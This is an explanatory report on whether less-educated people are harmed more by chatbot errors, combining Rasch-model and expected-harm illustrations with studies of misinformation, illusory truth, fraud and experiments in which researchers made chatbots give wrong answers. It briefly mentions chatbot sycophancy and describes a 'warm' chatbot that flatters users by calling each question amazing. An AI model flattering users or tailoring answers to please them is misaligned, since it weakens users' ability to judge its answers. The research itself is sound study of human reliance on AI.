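Educational testers use the same curve, known as the Rasch model, to relate a pupil's ability to the chance of answering a test question correctly. Here "exp" is the exponential function, and ability means only how good someone is at catching this kind of error. When ability equals difficulty, the person has a 50% chance of catching the error. That chance falls towards zero as the error gets harder and rises towards 100% as it gets easier.

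The gap between two users in how many errors they catch depends on how difficult the errors are, even if the users' abilities stay the same. If one user has an ability of +0.5 and another has −0.5 (both figures are invented), the abler user catches 62% of errors at a difficulty of 0 and the other catches 38%, a gap of about 24 percentage points. At a difficulty of 4, where the error might be a plausible but non-existent court case, they catch 2.9% and 1.1%, a gap of under 2 points. The gap is just as small at a difficulty of −4, where they catch 98.9% and 97.1%.

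A small gap in percentage points can still matter. The less able user misses 2.9% of the glaring errors and the more able user misses 1.1%, so the less able user misses more than two and a half times as many. That difference would be important if each of those errors were dangerous. For the hardest errors, the rates are 98.9% and 97.1%, which are practically the same.

The size of any gap therefore depends on the mix of errors that chatbots make, which can change as developers improve them. If each user meets 50 errors at difficulty 0 and 50 at difficulty 4, the abler user misses about 67 of the 100 and the less able user about 81. If developers then eliminate all the easier errors, each user meets only the 50 hard ones and misses about 49. Both are better off, and the less able user has gained more. But neither can catch more than one or two of the remaining errors, so schooling now gives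 almost no advantage. Real improvements are unlikely to be this tidy, and developers might remove hard errors too. But if the errors that survive tend to be the subtle ones, better chatbots could narrow the gap even if users learn nothing new.

The formula also implies that a researcher who tested people only on very subtle errors would find almost no difference between them, and might conclude that ability doesn't help. This is the reverse of the ceiling effect that Ettema and Kline described in easy knowledge quizzes. To find out whether schooling matters, researchers need to test people on moderately difficult errors and then learn how common such errors are in ordinary use.

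The curve simplifies by giving each person a single level of ability, though a plumber may spot a mistake about boilers instantly and miss one about pensions. It assumes that more ability always helps, so it can't represent someone whose education makes them too confident to check. It also counts only the errors caught, so a user who rejected every answer, an extreme case of underreliance, would have a perfect score but get no use out of the chatbot.

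### From uncaught errors to harm

How much harm errors do to someone depends on more than how many they catch. Over a given period, such as a year, a person's expected harm can be written as:

expected harm = questions asked × error rate × share of errors not caught × cost per uncaught error

The error rate is the share of answers that are wrong. The harm from a wrong answer can be measured in money, time, health or anything else, as long as the unit is the same for everyone in the comparison.

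In an invented example, a school-leaver asks a chatbot 100 questions in a year, gets wrong answers to 6% of them and catches 30% of the errors. A graduate asks 300, gets wrong answers to 5% and catches 50%. If each uncaught error does one unit of harm to either user, the figures are as follows.

| Illustrative figures for one year | School-leaver | Graduate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 100 | 300 |
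| Wrong answers received | 6 | 15 |
| Errors not caught | 4.2 | 7.5 |
| Harm per 100 questions | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Total harm | 4.2 | 7.5 |
| Total harm if the school-leaver's errors cost twice as much | 8.4 | 7.5 |

The school-leaver suffers 68% more harm per question than the graduate, but the graduate suffers more harm over the year because they ask three times as many questions. Someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot about a rash needs to know the harm per question. A health ministry that wants to know where most of the damage falls needs the total harm across everyone in each group.

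In this example, even if the school-leaver caught no errors, only 6 would get through, which is still fewer than the graduate's 7.5. So an experiment showing that less-educated people catch fewer errors would not by itself show that they suffer more harm overall. That would also require evidence about how much people use chatbots and what they ask.

If an uncaught error does the school-leaver twice as much harm as it does the graduate, perhaps because they have no savings to cover a missed benefits deadline, their total harm for the year rises to 8.4 and exceeds the graduate's. The tipping point is about 1.8 times as much harm per error. More use could also raise the school-leaver's total above the graduate's. If they too asked 300 questions, with the original error rate, catch rate and harm per error, they would miss 12.6 errors to the graduate's 7.5. As chatbots spread, less-educated users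 might therefore go from having less total harm than graduates to having more, without getting any worse at catching mistakes.

The formula measures harm from errors but leaves out what people gain from right answers, so it can't show whether someone would be better off without the chatbot. It also assumes that the error rate doesn't depend on what the user says. That is reasonable for a wrong opening time but not for sycophancy, which needs a separate calculation.

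The cost per uncaught error also has to be the average for the errors that get through, because the average for all errors can be misleading. Suppose someone receives ten wrong answers, five that would cost £1 each and five that would cost £99 each, and catches half of them. The average cost of all ten is £50, so five uncaught errors should come to £250. But if this person checks more carefully when a lot is at stake and catches the five expensive errors, they lose only £5, whereas if they catch the five trivial ones, they lose £495. A test that recorded only the share of errors caught would give a score of 50% either way.

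## Does more schooling help people tell true from false?

The argument that AI errors harm less-educated users more assumes that schooling helps people catch wrong answers as well as learn right ones. Research on headlines, rumours and trivia can test this assumption without involving AI. In most of these studies, participants judge whether statements are true and researchers count the mistakes. But two people can believe the same number of falsehoods for different reasons, so the count alone can mislead.

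Suppose Ana and Ben each read 20 true headlines and 20 false ones. Both believe 8 of the false ones, but Ana believes 16 of the true ones and Ben believes only 8. Ana can tell true from false to some extent and is fairly ready to believe what she reads. Ben can't tell them apart at all, since he believes the same share of each, and he believes only 8 false headlines because he doubts headlines in general. Telling him to be more sceptical would reduce his belief in true and false headlines equally.

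Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory. Discrimination is the ability to tell true statements from false ones, and response bias is a general leaning towards calling statements true, or towards calling them false. The usual formulas are:

discrimination = z(share of true headlines believed) − z(share of false headlines believed)

response bias = (z(share of true headlines believed) + z(share of false headlines believed)) ÷ 2

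Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 40% becomes −0.25. Ana's discrimination is 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09 and Ben's is 0. Ana leans towards believing, with a response bias of about 0.3, and Ben leans towards doubting, with a bias of −0.25.

### Judging headlines

In *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, the largest analysis of this kind, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024) pooled the raw data from 31 American experiments, with 11,561 participants and 256,337 judgements of headlines. Participants judged about 68% of headlines correctly. The researchers had expected better-educated people to be better at telling true headlines from false ones. The estimated advantage was 0.07, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.13, so the data fit a small benefit or none. Better-educated people were slightly more inclined to call headlines true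 (0.10).

Analytical thinking mattered far more than schooling. The experiments measured it with the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. People who did well on such puzzles were better at telling true headlines from false ones (0.66) and leaned towards calling headlines false (−0.19).

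Each of these figures compares someone one standard deviation above the average with someone one standard deviation below it. For a person typical in every other way, the figures are roughly as follows.

| Person | Chance of believing a true headline | Chance of believing a false headline |
|---|---|---|
| Less schooling | 69% | 26% |
| More schooling | 74% | 28% |
| Weaker analytical thinking | 69% | 36% |
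| Stronger analytical thinking | 74% | 19% |

On these figures, people with more schooling correctly identify more true headlines but also mistake slightly more false ones for true. This counts against the premise, because catching errors means rejecting false statements. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Educated but easily fooled*, a summary for the public, better-educated people are just as likely to fall for misinformation as anyone else.

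That wording is too strong, because Sultan and colleagues estimated the effects of schooling and analytical thinking together. Their estimate for education compares people who have different amounts of schooling but do equally well on the analytical thinking puzzles. If people with more schooling also tend to reason better, whether because school taught them to or because good reasoners stay in school longer, the estimate leaves out that advantage. An answer to whether less-educated users are worse at spotting errors should include it.

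By a standard formula, the total gap between the education groups is roughly the education estimate plus the product of the analytical-thinking estimate and the correlation between the two traits. If that correlation were 0.2 (an invented figure), the gap in discrimination would be 0.07 + 0.2 × 0.66 = 0.20. With equal numbers of true and false headlines, better-educated people would then judge about 3 percentage points more of them correctly, instead of about 1. This would still be a small advantage. Sultan and colleagues had no puzzle scores for almost a third of their data and filled in the average. Their adjustment for reasoning was therefore incomplete, and the 0.07 may already include some of the effect of reasoning.

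The experiments also provide little evidence about people with the least schooling. Sultan and colleagues had to sort participants into three levels of education, and the lowest combined people who had finished secondary school with people who had not. All the participants were American, and many had signed up on websites that pay people to take part in research.

In most of the experiments, half the headlines were false, a much higher share than people normally see. When falsehoods are rare, a readiness to believe causes fewer errors. If 6 of 100 headlines were false, the chances in the table imply that the person with more schooling would judge about 74 correctly and the person with less schooling about 69, although each would believe one or two of the false ones. So better-educated people could be better informed overall without being any better at catching errors.

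### Conspiracy theories

Research on conspiracy theories seems to point the other way. Van Prooijen (2017), in *Why Education Predicts Decreased Belief in Conspiracy Theories*, reported two studies, one with a nationally representative sample, in which better-educated people believed fewer such theories. In both studies, they were also less inclined to believe that complex problems have simple solutions, and they felt less powerless, which might explain the link. Differences in analytic thinking accounted for the part of the link explained by belief in simple solutions.

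People with more education tend to believe conspiracy theories less, and the link is fairly consistent but weak. In *The sociodemographic correlates of conspiracism* (2024), Enders, Klofstad and colleagues asked 2,021 American adults about 39 conspiracy theories, from the Kennedy assassination to COVID-19. The correlation between education and belief averaged −0.10, so schooling accounted for about 1% of the variation in a typical belief. The correlation was statistically significant for more than four in five of the theories, but for fewer once the researchers adjusted for income, age and other traits. A survey of 26,416 people in 20 other countries showed the same general pattern.

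These results conflict less with the headline experiments than they seem to. A questionnaire containing only conspiracy theories can't separate discrimination from response bias, because someone who rejects every claim gets a perfect score. Most true headlines in the experiments came from mainstream news outlets, while conspiracy theories usually accuse such institutions of lying, so people who trust mainstream institutions will tend to believe the headlines and reject the theories. If people with more schooling tend to have more of this trust, it could explain both results even if they are no better at checking claims.

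Feeling powerless might explain why someone believes the government is hiding something, but it probably doesn't explain why anyone would accept the wrong dose of a medicine or the wrong closing date for a grant. Most chatbot errors are more like the wrong dose or date. Analytic thinking is the part of van Prooijen's explanation most likely to apply to them, and it was also what mattered in the headline experiments. Schooling and reasoning can even have opposite associations. *Narcissistic susceptibility to conspiracy beliefs exaggerated by education, reduced by cognitive reflection* reports that the link between narcissism and conspiracy belief was stronger among better-educated people but weaker among those who did well on tests of reflection.

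### When people know the right answer

Even someone who has learned the relevant fact may not use it. People tend to find a statement more believable when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is fluency. Familiar statements are easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

Repeating a statement makes it seem truer, and researchers used to assume that this happened only when people didn't know the answer. Lisa Fazio and colleagues tested that assumption in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) with statements that contradicted facts their participants knew, such as a claim that the Atlantic is the largest ocean. Repetition made even these seem truer. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence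 for an illusory truth effect*. After correcting for signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, they estimated that repetition raises a statement's rated truth by 0.37 standard deviations, usually considered a small effect. They also noted that earlier studies had found the effect in people of differing cognitive ability.

Political commitment doesn't prevent this effect of repetition either. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports that people who accepted climate science still found claims against it more believable if they had already seen them.

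How much knowledge helps depends on whether people search their memory before or after they go by a feeling of ease. Fazio and colleagues concluded that people can judge a statement by ease before they search their memory. On the rival account, people search their memory first and go by ease only if they find nothing. Suppose that someone can recall the fact that refutes a false statement 80% of the time, and otherwise guesses "true" half the time. On either account, they have a 10% chance of believing a new false statement. Now suppose that repeating the statement gives them a 10% chance of judging it true by ease whenever they reach that step. Their chance of believing it rises to 19% if ease comes first, but only to 11% if memory comes first.

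*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) tested these accounts against each other. It first reanalysed data from seven earlier experiments, including two by Fazio and colleagues, and found that improved versions of the two accounts fitted the data about equally well. In a new experiment, 198 people rated 60 statements for interest and later judged whether 120 statements, half of them repeated, were true. Repetition raised belief in plausible false statements by 0.25 standard deviations and in highly implausible ones by 0.17. Only the account in which memory comes first fitted these results well.

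In a second experiment, 126 people in Germany saw a helpful hint before some statements. Before a statement about whether gliders or helicopters lack engines, they might read that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not. The hints made people much better at telling true from false but did not shrink the effect of repetition. So knowledge helps a lot in judging statements, even if repetition still influences people. Age may also matter. Brashier, Umanath and colleagues (2017), in *Competing cues*, found that older adults relied on what they knew even when a false statement had become familiar.

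These experiments concern knowledge of particular facts, not schooling. They support one part of the premise, that knowing a subject helps, but a law degree gives no special protection against a repeated falsehood about helicopters. By this reasoning, a chatbot user who repeats a question and keeps getting the same wrong answer would find it more convincing each time, unless they know enough to reject it.

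### Looking it up

Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) found in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* that searching online to check the news, which teachers and technology companies often recommend, can make false news more convincing. In the first of five experiments, they showed recent news articles to about 3,000 Americans and encouraged a random half to search for more information before judging whether the articles were true. People encouraged to search were 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate an article as true when professional fact-checkers had rated it false or misleading.

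In the second experiment, people judged whether an article was true, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed their answer to false. The result was similar when other people searched for the same articles three to six months later, after fact-checkers had had time to respond.

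Searching also tended to raise belief in true articles. In the first experiment, the rise was 7.2 points, slightly more than for false articles, so searching mostly made people more likely to believe whatever they had read. In the second experiment, belief rose by only 2.1 points for true articles and by 7.1 for false ones, so searching seems to have made people worse at telling them apart.

For the fifth experiment, Aslett and colleagues recorded what Google returned. About 9% of searches consisted of the false article's own headline or web address. Of those, 77% brought up at least one unreliable news source, compared with 21% of other searches. One article warned of an "engineered famine". Among searches for "famine", 63% of those that included the word "engineered" returned at least one unreliable source, and none of the others did. People who saw unreliable results were more likely to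 believe the false article than people who had not searched, while people who saw only very reliable results were not. The researchers didn't assign the results at random, so this doesn't prove that unreliable results caused the belief.

People with low digital literacy, or skill with the internet, were the most likely to paste a headline into a search engine. Aslett and colleagues recorded schooling only to adjust for it, so their study doesn't show whether less-educated people search less well. In Ulloa and colleagues' experiment on policy topics, better-educated people gained more from searching, which makes this plausible. But the experiment tested what people learned, not whether they could reject a falsehood.

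Searching online can also help people recognize misinformation. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched online, after which they rated the videos as less credible. This may be partly because the web held a great deal of reliable material on COVID-19 by mid-2020. However, Aslett and colleagues found the opposite effect for news articles about the pandemic in June of that year. The results may differ because people searched for different things.

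None of this helps unless a person suspects that something needs checking. In surveys by Yang and colleagues, less-educated Americans who used more social media tended to feel better informed without learning as much as others did. Among racial minorities, heavier use was associated with a wider education gap in factual knowledge, and a narrower one in perceived knowledge, than among White Americans. But minorities as a whole gained more of both kinds of knowledge than White Americans did. If people check less when they feel well informed, less-educated users could miss errors they were able to find. Yang and colleagues did not measure checking, however, and a survey can't show that social media caused people to feel better informed.

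### Contested topics

Lind and Boomgaarden found the usual education gap in knowledge only on politically uncontested topics. *Mass Media Flow and Differential Distribution of Politically Disputed Beliefs*, a 2009 paper by Douglas Hindman, had offered a reason for this. According to Hindman's belief gap hypothesis, once political parties dispute a question, such as whether the climate is warming, ideology predicts people's beliefs better than education does. The hypothesis also predicts that further publicity widens the gap between political camps rather than the gap between more and less educated people.

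More education can even go with wider political disagreement. In *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs on controversial science topics*, Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff (2017) found that American liberals and conservatives with little education held fairly similar views on subjects such as climate change and stem cell research, while those with more education disagreed more. *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy* compares the pattern to a funnel that widens as education rises. One explanation is that educated people use their skills to defend their own side. Another, closer to Zaller's account of political awareness, is that they know better what their side thinks.

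The pattern depends on the topic. *Understanding factual belief polarization* reports that factual beliefs about climate change were more polarised among more educated people. The link was less clear for income redistribution and absent for immigration. Drummond and Fischhoff found little polarisation over nanotechnology. In the experiment described in *Contested science*, 8.8% of participants became more extreme after reading evidence about nanotechnology, compared with 11.9% for climate change. But *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research* lists nanotechnology among the subjects that divide educated people from different social groups, so researchers don't fully agree on which topics are contested.

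Beliefs can also become more polarised without becoming less accurate. Imagine that among people with little schooling, 50% of liberals and 40% of conservatives accept a well-established finding, and that among graduates the figures are 80% and 40%. The political gap has grown from 10 points to 40, yet graduates are better informed on average (60% against 45%, if the two camps are the same size), and neither camp's graduates are worse informed than its less-educated members. To show that education makes people worse at recognising the truth, a study would have to find that educated people on one side are wrong more often than less-educated people on the same side. Many studies of polarisation measure concern or support for a policy, for which there is no correct answer.

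The headline experiments provide a partial check, since every headline was either true or false. Sultan and colleagues found that people were readier to believe headlines that suited their party, and that this leaning was slightly stronger among good analytical thinkers, though some large studies have not found that difference. The leaning did not make either group measurably worse at telling true headlines from false ones, and good analytical thinkers were still much better at it overall. Sultan and colleagues tested this for analytical thinking, not schooling, so the idea that education itself makes people better at defending falsehoods remains mostly a guess.

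### Who falls for fraud?

Fraud is a harsher test than a headline quiz because people lose money when they fail it. How schooling is related to falling for fraud depends on the type of fraud. In the United States, Karla Pak and Doug Shadel's *AARP Foundation National Fraud Victim Study* (2011) found that victims of investment fraud tended to have more schooling and higher incomes than the general public, while victims of lottery fraud tended to have less of both.

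Victim surveys combine the chance of receiving a fraudulent offer with the chance of believing it, so they can't show on their own that education makes people easier to cheat. People selling fake investments look for targets with savings, who are more often well educated, and people with nothing to invest rarely hear the pitch. Lottery fraud costs little to enter, and the promised prize would matter most to people who are short of money. Separating exposure from belief would require showing the same fraudulent offers to people with different amounts of schooling. The test would also need genuine offers, because someone who rejects every offer avoids fraud without having to tell true from false.

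## Who accepts a chatbot's wrong answer?

Surveys of fraud victims can't separate encountering a false offer from believing it, but experiments with chatbots can, because researchers choose the questions, make the chatbot answer some of them wrongly and see who accepts the wrong answers. These experiments show that acceptance is common and varies a great deal between people. They provide much less evidence about schooling, which was not analysed in the most informative of them.

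### How often people go along

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people at a university laboratory seven puzzles from the cognitive reflection test. Each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer, as in the bat-and-ball problem. A third of the participants, chosen at random, worked alone. The rest had a chatbot beside each puzzle and could use it as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

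People opened the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with a chatbot solved 71.0% when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty.

The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. People working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong, often presumably by falling for the same tempting answer, so some of those who followed the chatbot would have made the mistake anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, or 14.3 percentage points, is a better measure of the harm, but it includes puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot. Dividing the drop by the 52.8% of puzzles on which they did open it gives about 27 correct answers lost for every 100 times people consulted the faulty chatbot. This calculation, which Ulloa and colleagues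 used for encouragement to search, assumes that an unopened chatbot makes no difference.

People accepted fewer wrong answers when they had more reason to be careful. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them after every puzzle whether they had got it right. These participants rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% for the others. Across all the experiments, with 1,372 people, those who consulted a faulty chatbot followed it 73% of the time. They rejected its answer and found the right one 20% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7% of the time.

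People can also protect themselves by declining to answer, which these puzzles did not measure. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments on this with 3,132 participants. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in a cartoon, because a language model trained mostly on text would probably get them wrong. The model they used almost always did. (Stronger models often answered correctly, but all three that the researchers tried failed to name the car one character drives.)

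In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the later experiments, when no money was at stake, people without AI got an average of 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2%, so the AI must have replaced some correct answers as well as filling in blanks. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people without AI rated theirs at 30 out of 100 and people with it at 76.

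Paying for accuracy helped a little. Marcoccia and colleagues offered some participants 10 cents for each correct answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one and paid nothing for "I don't know", so answering paid only if a person had a better than even chance of being right. In the experiment that measured confidence, paid participants with AI rated theirs at about 74, so answering must have seemed sensible to them. But they got only 17% of the questions right and said "I don't know" to 2%, so they lost about 6 cents a question. Paid participants without AI lost about 1 cent. The AI did harm by making people confident, and a penalty for wrong answers does little to deter people who think they are right.

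Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants can't have been delegating sensibly, since the advice was nearly always wrong. Delegating did turn out badly, but participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail. Someone whose chatbot is usually right has a reason to trust it on a new question. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested whether mostly correct advice reduces "I don't know" answers as much.

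*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a bad chatbot over time. Participants discussed five reasoning questions, one after another, with an assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, and the always-right one did no better, at 38%.

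Jones and colleagues had chosen questions that people find hard. The 90 students who tried them out scored 47% on average, when guessing would give 50%. Participants therefore had little knowledge to help them catch a mistake, and without feedback they had almost no other way to catch one. On questions like these, two people with very different schooling might do equally badly, as the formula for hard-to-spot errors implies.

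Researchers arranged the errors in all these experiments. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a small study in which participants thought aloud while questioning ChatGPT, which made its own mistakes. In 9 of the 13 cases where its first response was wrong, the participant's final answer matched the wrong one. Thirteen cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but they suggest that people also accept wrong answers that researchers haven't arranged.

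### Medical decisions

When the chatbot is right more often, people may have the opposite problem. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what the condition might be and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or waiting. They randomly assigned each participant to use one of three language models or their usual source.

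Given the full descriptions, the models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the people using their own sources. Some participants left out details the model needed. Others underrelied on the model, leaving a correct suggestion from the conversation out of their final answer. A study that counted only accepted errors would not capture this underreliance.

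The study mainly compared tools, not people with different amounts of schooling. But describing symptoms fully and picking the right suggestion out of several could depend on education, much as finding a good page did in the German search experiment. If less-educated people find these tasks harder, a chatbot could serve them worse even if they are no more likely than anyone else to accept a wrong answer.

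### Trust and reasoning

Shaw and Nave did not examine schooling in their main analyses, so the best available clues are the traits they did examine: trust in AI, need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking) and fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, measured with a two-minute test). Among the puzzles on which people had consulted a faulty chatbot, they compared cases where people followed it with cases where people rejected it and found the right answer.

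Trust made the most difference. People's odds of following the wrong advice were 4.4 times as high with each additional standard deviation of trust, 0.46 times as high with each additional standard deviation of need for cognition, and 0.37 times as high with each additional standard deviation of fluid intelligence. Jones and colleagues also found that people with a high need for cognition were best at resisting persuasion.

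These results fit the headline experiments, in which analytical thinking mattered much more than schooling. But people can check a puzzle by solving it. Someone who works out that the ball costs 5 cents can tell that a chatbot's answer of 10 cents is wrong without already being suspicious of the chatbot. People can't work out a grant's closing date by reasoning, so fluid intelligence may protect them much less against errors of that kind.

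### When people are free to check

A closing date is easy to look up, and most chatbot users can use a search engine. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) took this into account. Its 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions on subjects such as geography, finance and biology, each with four options. A chatbot's answer appeared beside every question. Each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones, and the researchers randomized which questions the chatbot got wrong. About half the participants saw a neutral chatbot, and the rest saw a warm one that used emojis and called each question amazing.

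Participants could ask the chatbot follow-up questions, click a button that opened Google results or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited. At the end, they rated their trust in chatbots generally and their familiarity with seven terms, including "hallucination", "token" and "prompt". Yazan and colleagues called the familiarity score chatbot literacy. It is a narrow form of AI literacy, which is knowledge of what AI systems are, how they fail and how to use them.

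The researchers modelled the chance of a correct final answer separately for questions the chatbot got wrong and questions it got right. When the chatbot was wrong, the coefficient for literacy was 0.41, meaning the odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high for each additional standard deviation of literacy. The table converts all the coefficients in this way. Figures above 1 mean that people who scored higher did better.

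| One standard deviation more of | Odds of a correct answer when the chatbot was wrong | Odds of a correct answer when the chatbot was right |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot literacy | × 1.51 | × 0.86 (not significant) |
| Trust in chatbots | × 0.69 | × 1.72 |
| Felt familiarity with the topic | × 0.64 | × 1.42 |
| Confidence in one's own answer | × 1.46 | × 1.06 (not significant) |
| Belief that the question was hard for the chatbot | × 2.48 | × 0.21 |

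Trust works like a general tendency to accept the chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong. More trusting people did worse when the chatbot was wrong (a coefficient of −0.37) and better when it was right, and the two effects roughly cancelled out over all six questions. People who believed that a question was too hard for the chatbot did better when it was wrong and worse when it was right. Literacy looks more like an ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, since it helped when the chatbot was wrong without clearly hurting when it was right. Over all six questions, the benefit of literacy was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance.

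Even so, more literate participants were only slightly less likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong, and the difference was well within what chance could produce. They also did not check significantly more often. With four options, a person can reject the chatbot's answer and still choose another wrong one, so literacy may have helped mainly in choosing among the remaining options. Yazan and colleagues suggest that literate users were better at judging what they found.

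When the chatbot was wrong, feeling familiar with the topic lowered accuracy (a coefficient of −0.45), probably because the researchers had chosen wrong answers that often turn up in search results. One question asked which non-primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. The chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants, and the right answer was bottlenose dolphins. The elephant study became more famous, so a person who half remembers it would find both the topic and the wrong answer familiar. Most participants rated their familiarity very low, so the study shows the effect of slight familiarity rather than expertise.

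Checking was a personal habit. Eighty-two participants visited ordinary websites on all six questions, while 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots were much less likely to visit these sites, but whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people visited them. Visiting more ordinary websites did not predict a correct answer. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they did so most. This suggests that something else about these people, rather than the second opinion, explains their accuracy.

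The order of the questions makes some of these results hard to interpret. Participants rated their familiarity, their confidence and the difficulty for the chatbot after answering each question, so someone who had just caught a mistake would naturally conclude that the question was hard for the chatbot. They rated their trust after all six questions, and Shaw and Nave also measured trust after the puzzles. Low trust may therefore be partly a result of catching errors, not only a cause. Literacy is less likely to be affected, because catching a factual error doesn't teach participants technical terms such as "token".

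### Why AI literacy can help and mislead

AI literacy has the opposite association in research on how accurately people judge their own performance. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026), Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants scored about 3 points higher than a comparison population that took the test without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. A second study with 452 people gave similar results.

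Without AI, people who do badly on such tests usually overestimate themselves the most (the Dunning–Kruger effect). With AI, this pattern disappeared, and people at every skill level overestimated themselves. Those with higher AI literacy were more confident but judged their performance less accurately.

This is compatible with the finding of Yazan and colleagues, who counted correct answers, while Fernandes and colleagues compared people's scores with what they thought they had scored. If a novice solves 10 of 20 problems and guesses 13, and an AI-literate person solves 12 and guesses 17, the AI-literate person has the higher score but overestimates it by 5 points instead of 3.

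Experience with AI probably increases both knowledge of it and trust in it. Someone can know that chatbots make things up and still feel sure that a particular answer is right. In Yazan and colleagues' study, people who used chatbots more often knew more of the terms (a correlation of 0.41) but also trusted chatbots more (0.33). *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,503 American adults by Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, found a similar pattern. Compared with people who knew nothing about generative AI, those who were very familiar with it had 2.6 times the odds of thinking it often makes mistakes and 2.3 times the odds of trusting its results.

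The measures of literacy also differ. Someone can recognise the word "transformer" without knowing when to check a chatbot's claim. Neither study trained anyone, and people who learn about AI may already be more capable, or more enthusiastic about it, than people who don't. The results therefore can't show what would happen if less-educated users took a course in AI literacy.

In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, about three quarters of those asked about checking AI output said they did it at least some of the time. Similarly, 72% of participants in the browser-tracking experiment opened at least one other source, although the two groups differed and the survey relied on people's own reports. Many participants in the experiment still ended up with wrong answers, so a high rate of checking in a survey is not good evidence that people catch errors.

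### What the experiments recorded about schooling

Yazan and colleagues asked participants about their education but left it out of every model. They explained that education was correlated with age (0.188) and age with chatbot literacy (−0.201), and that they wanted to avoid overlapping variables and keep their models small. But correlations this weak would not have stopped them from estimating the effects separately. Without education in the models, the result for chatbot literacy may include some effect of schooling or hide one.

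Even if they had included education, they would probably have detected only a fairly large effect. Their estimates for literacy and trust had a margin of error of about 0.33 either way. With a similar margin for education, an effect that changed the odds by a factor of less than about 1.4 per standard deviation could easily have looked like chance. Two thirds of the sample had degrees, and only one participant had not gone beyond lower secondary school. Many people also gave up when they had to install the browser extension, so those who stayed may have been unusually comfortable with computers.

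The other main experiments provide even less evidence on this question. Marcoccia and colleagues report no education data. The first experiment by Jones and colleagues used only undergraduates, who differ little in schooling. Shaw and Nave tested participants from a university laboratory and people online, and focused on reasoning and trust.

Several other teams recorded education, so the data for a direct test may already exist. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), 560 American adults, 56% of whom had at least a bachelor's degree, judged chatbot answers that were genuine or contained minor or major hallucinations. Including genuine answers makes it possible to separate the ability to spot errors from a general tendency to doubt. In one experiment from *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), 57% of participants had a four-year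 degree. Participants were slightly more confident in their answers when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, possibly because the correct answers were less intuitive.

A reanalysis could compare graduates with everyone else in these samples, but it would reveal little about people who left school early. The worry about less-educated users is mostly about this group, which hardly appears in this research. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), an experiment on when people rely on AI advisors, 63 of the 121 participants had at least a bachelor's degree and 2 had not finished high school.

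### Is there room for an education gap?

The gap between two groups must be small if nearly everyone in both accepts wrong answers, as with the hardest errors in the Rasch model. But if the average is 80%, as it was when people consulted the faulty chatbot in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, two groups of equal size could differ by as much as 40 percentage points, with one at 100% and the other at 60%.

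The rate also depends on the task. The model fitted by Yazan and colleagues implies that a typical participant in the browser-tracking experiment had roughly a 35% chance of agreeing with the neutral chatbot when it was wrong, and a 53% chance with the warm one. In the film experiments, people with AI and no money at stake said "I don't know" to only 1% to 6% of the questions, so any effect of schooling on people's willingness to admit ignorance can't show up much there.

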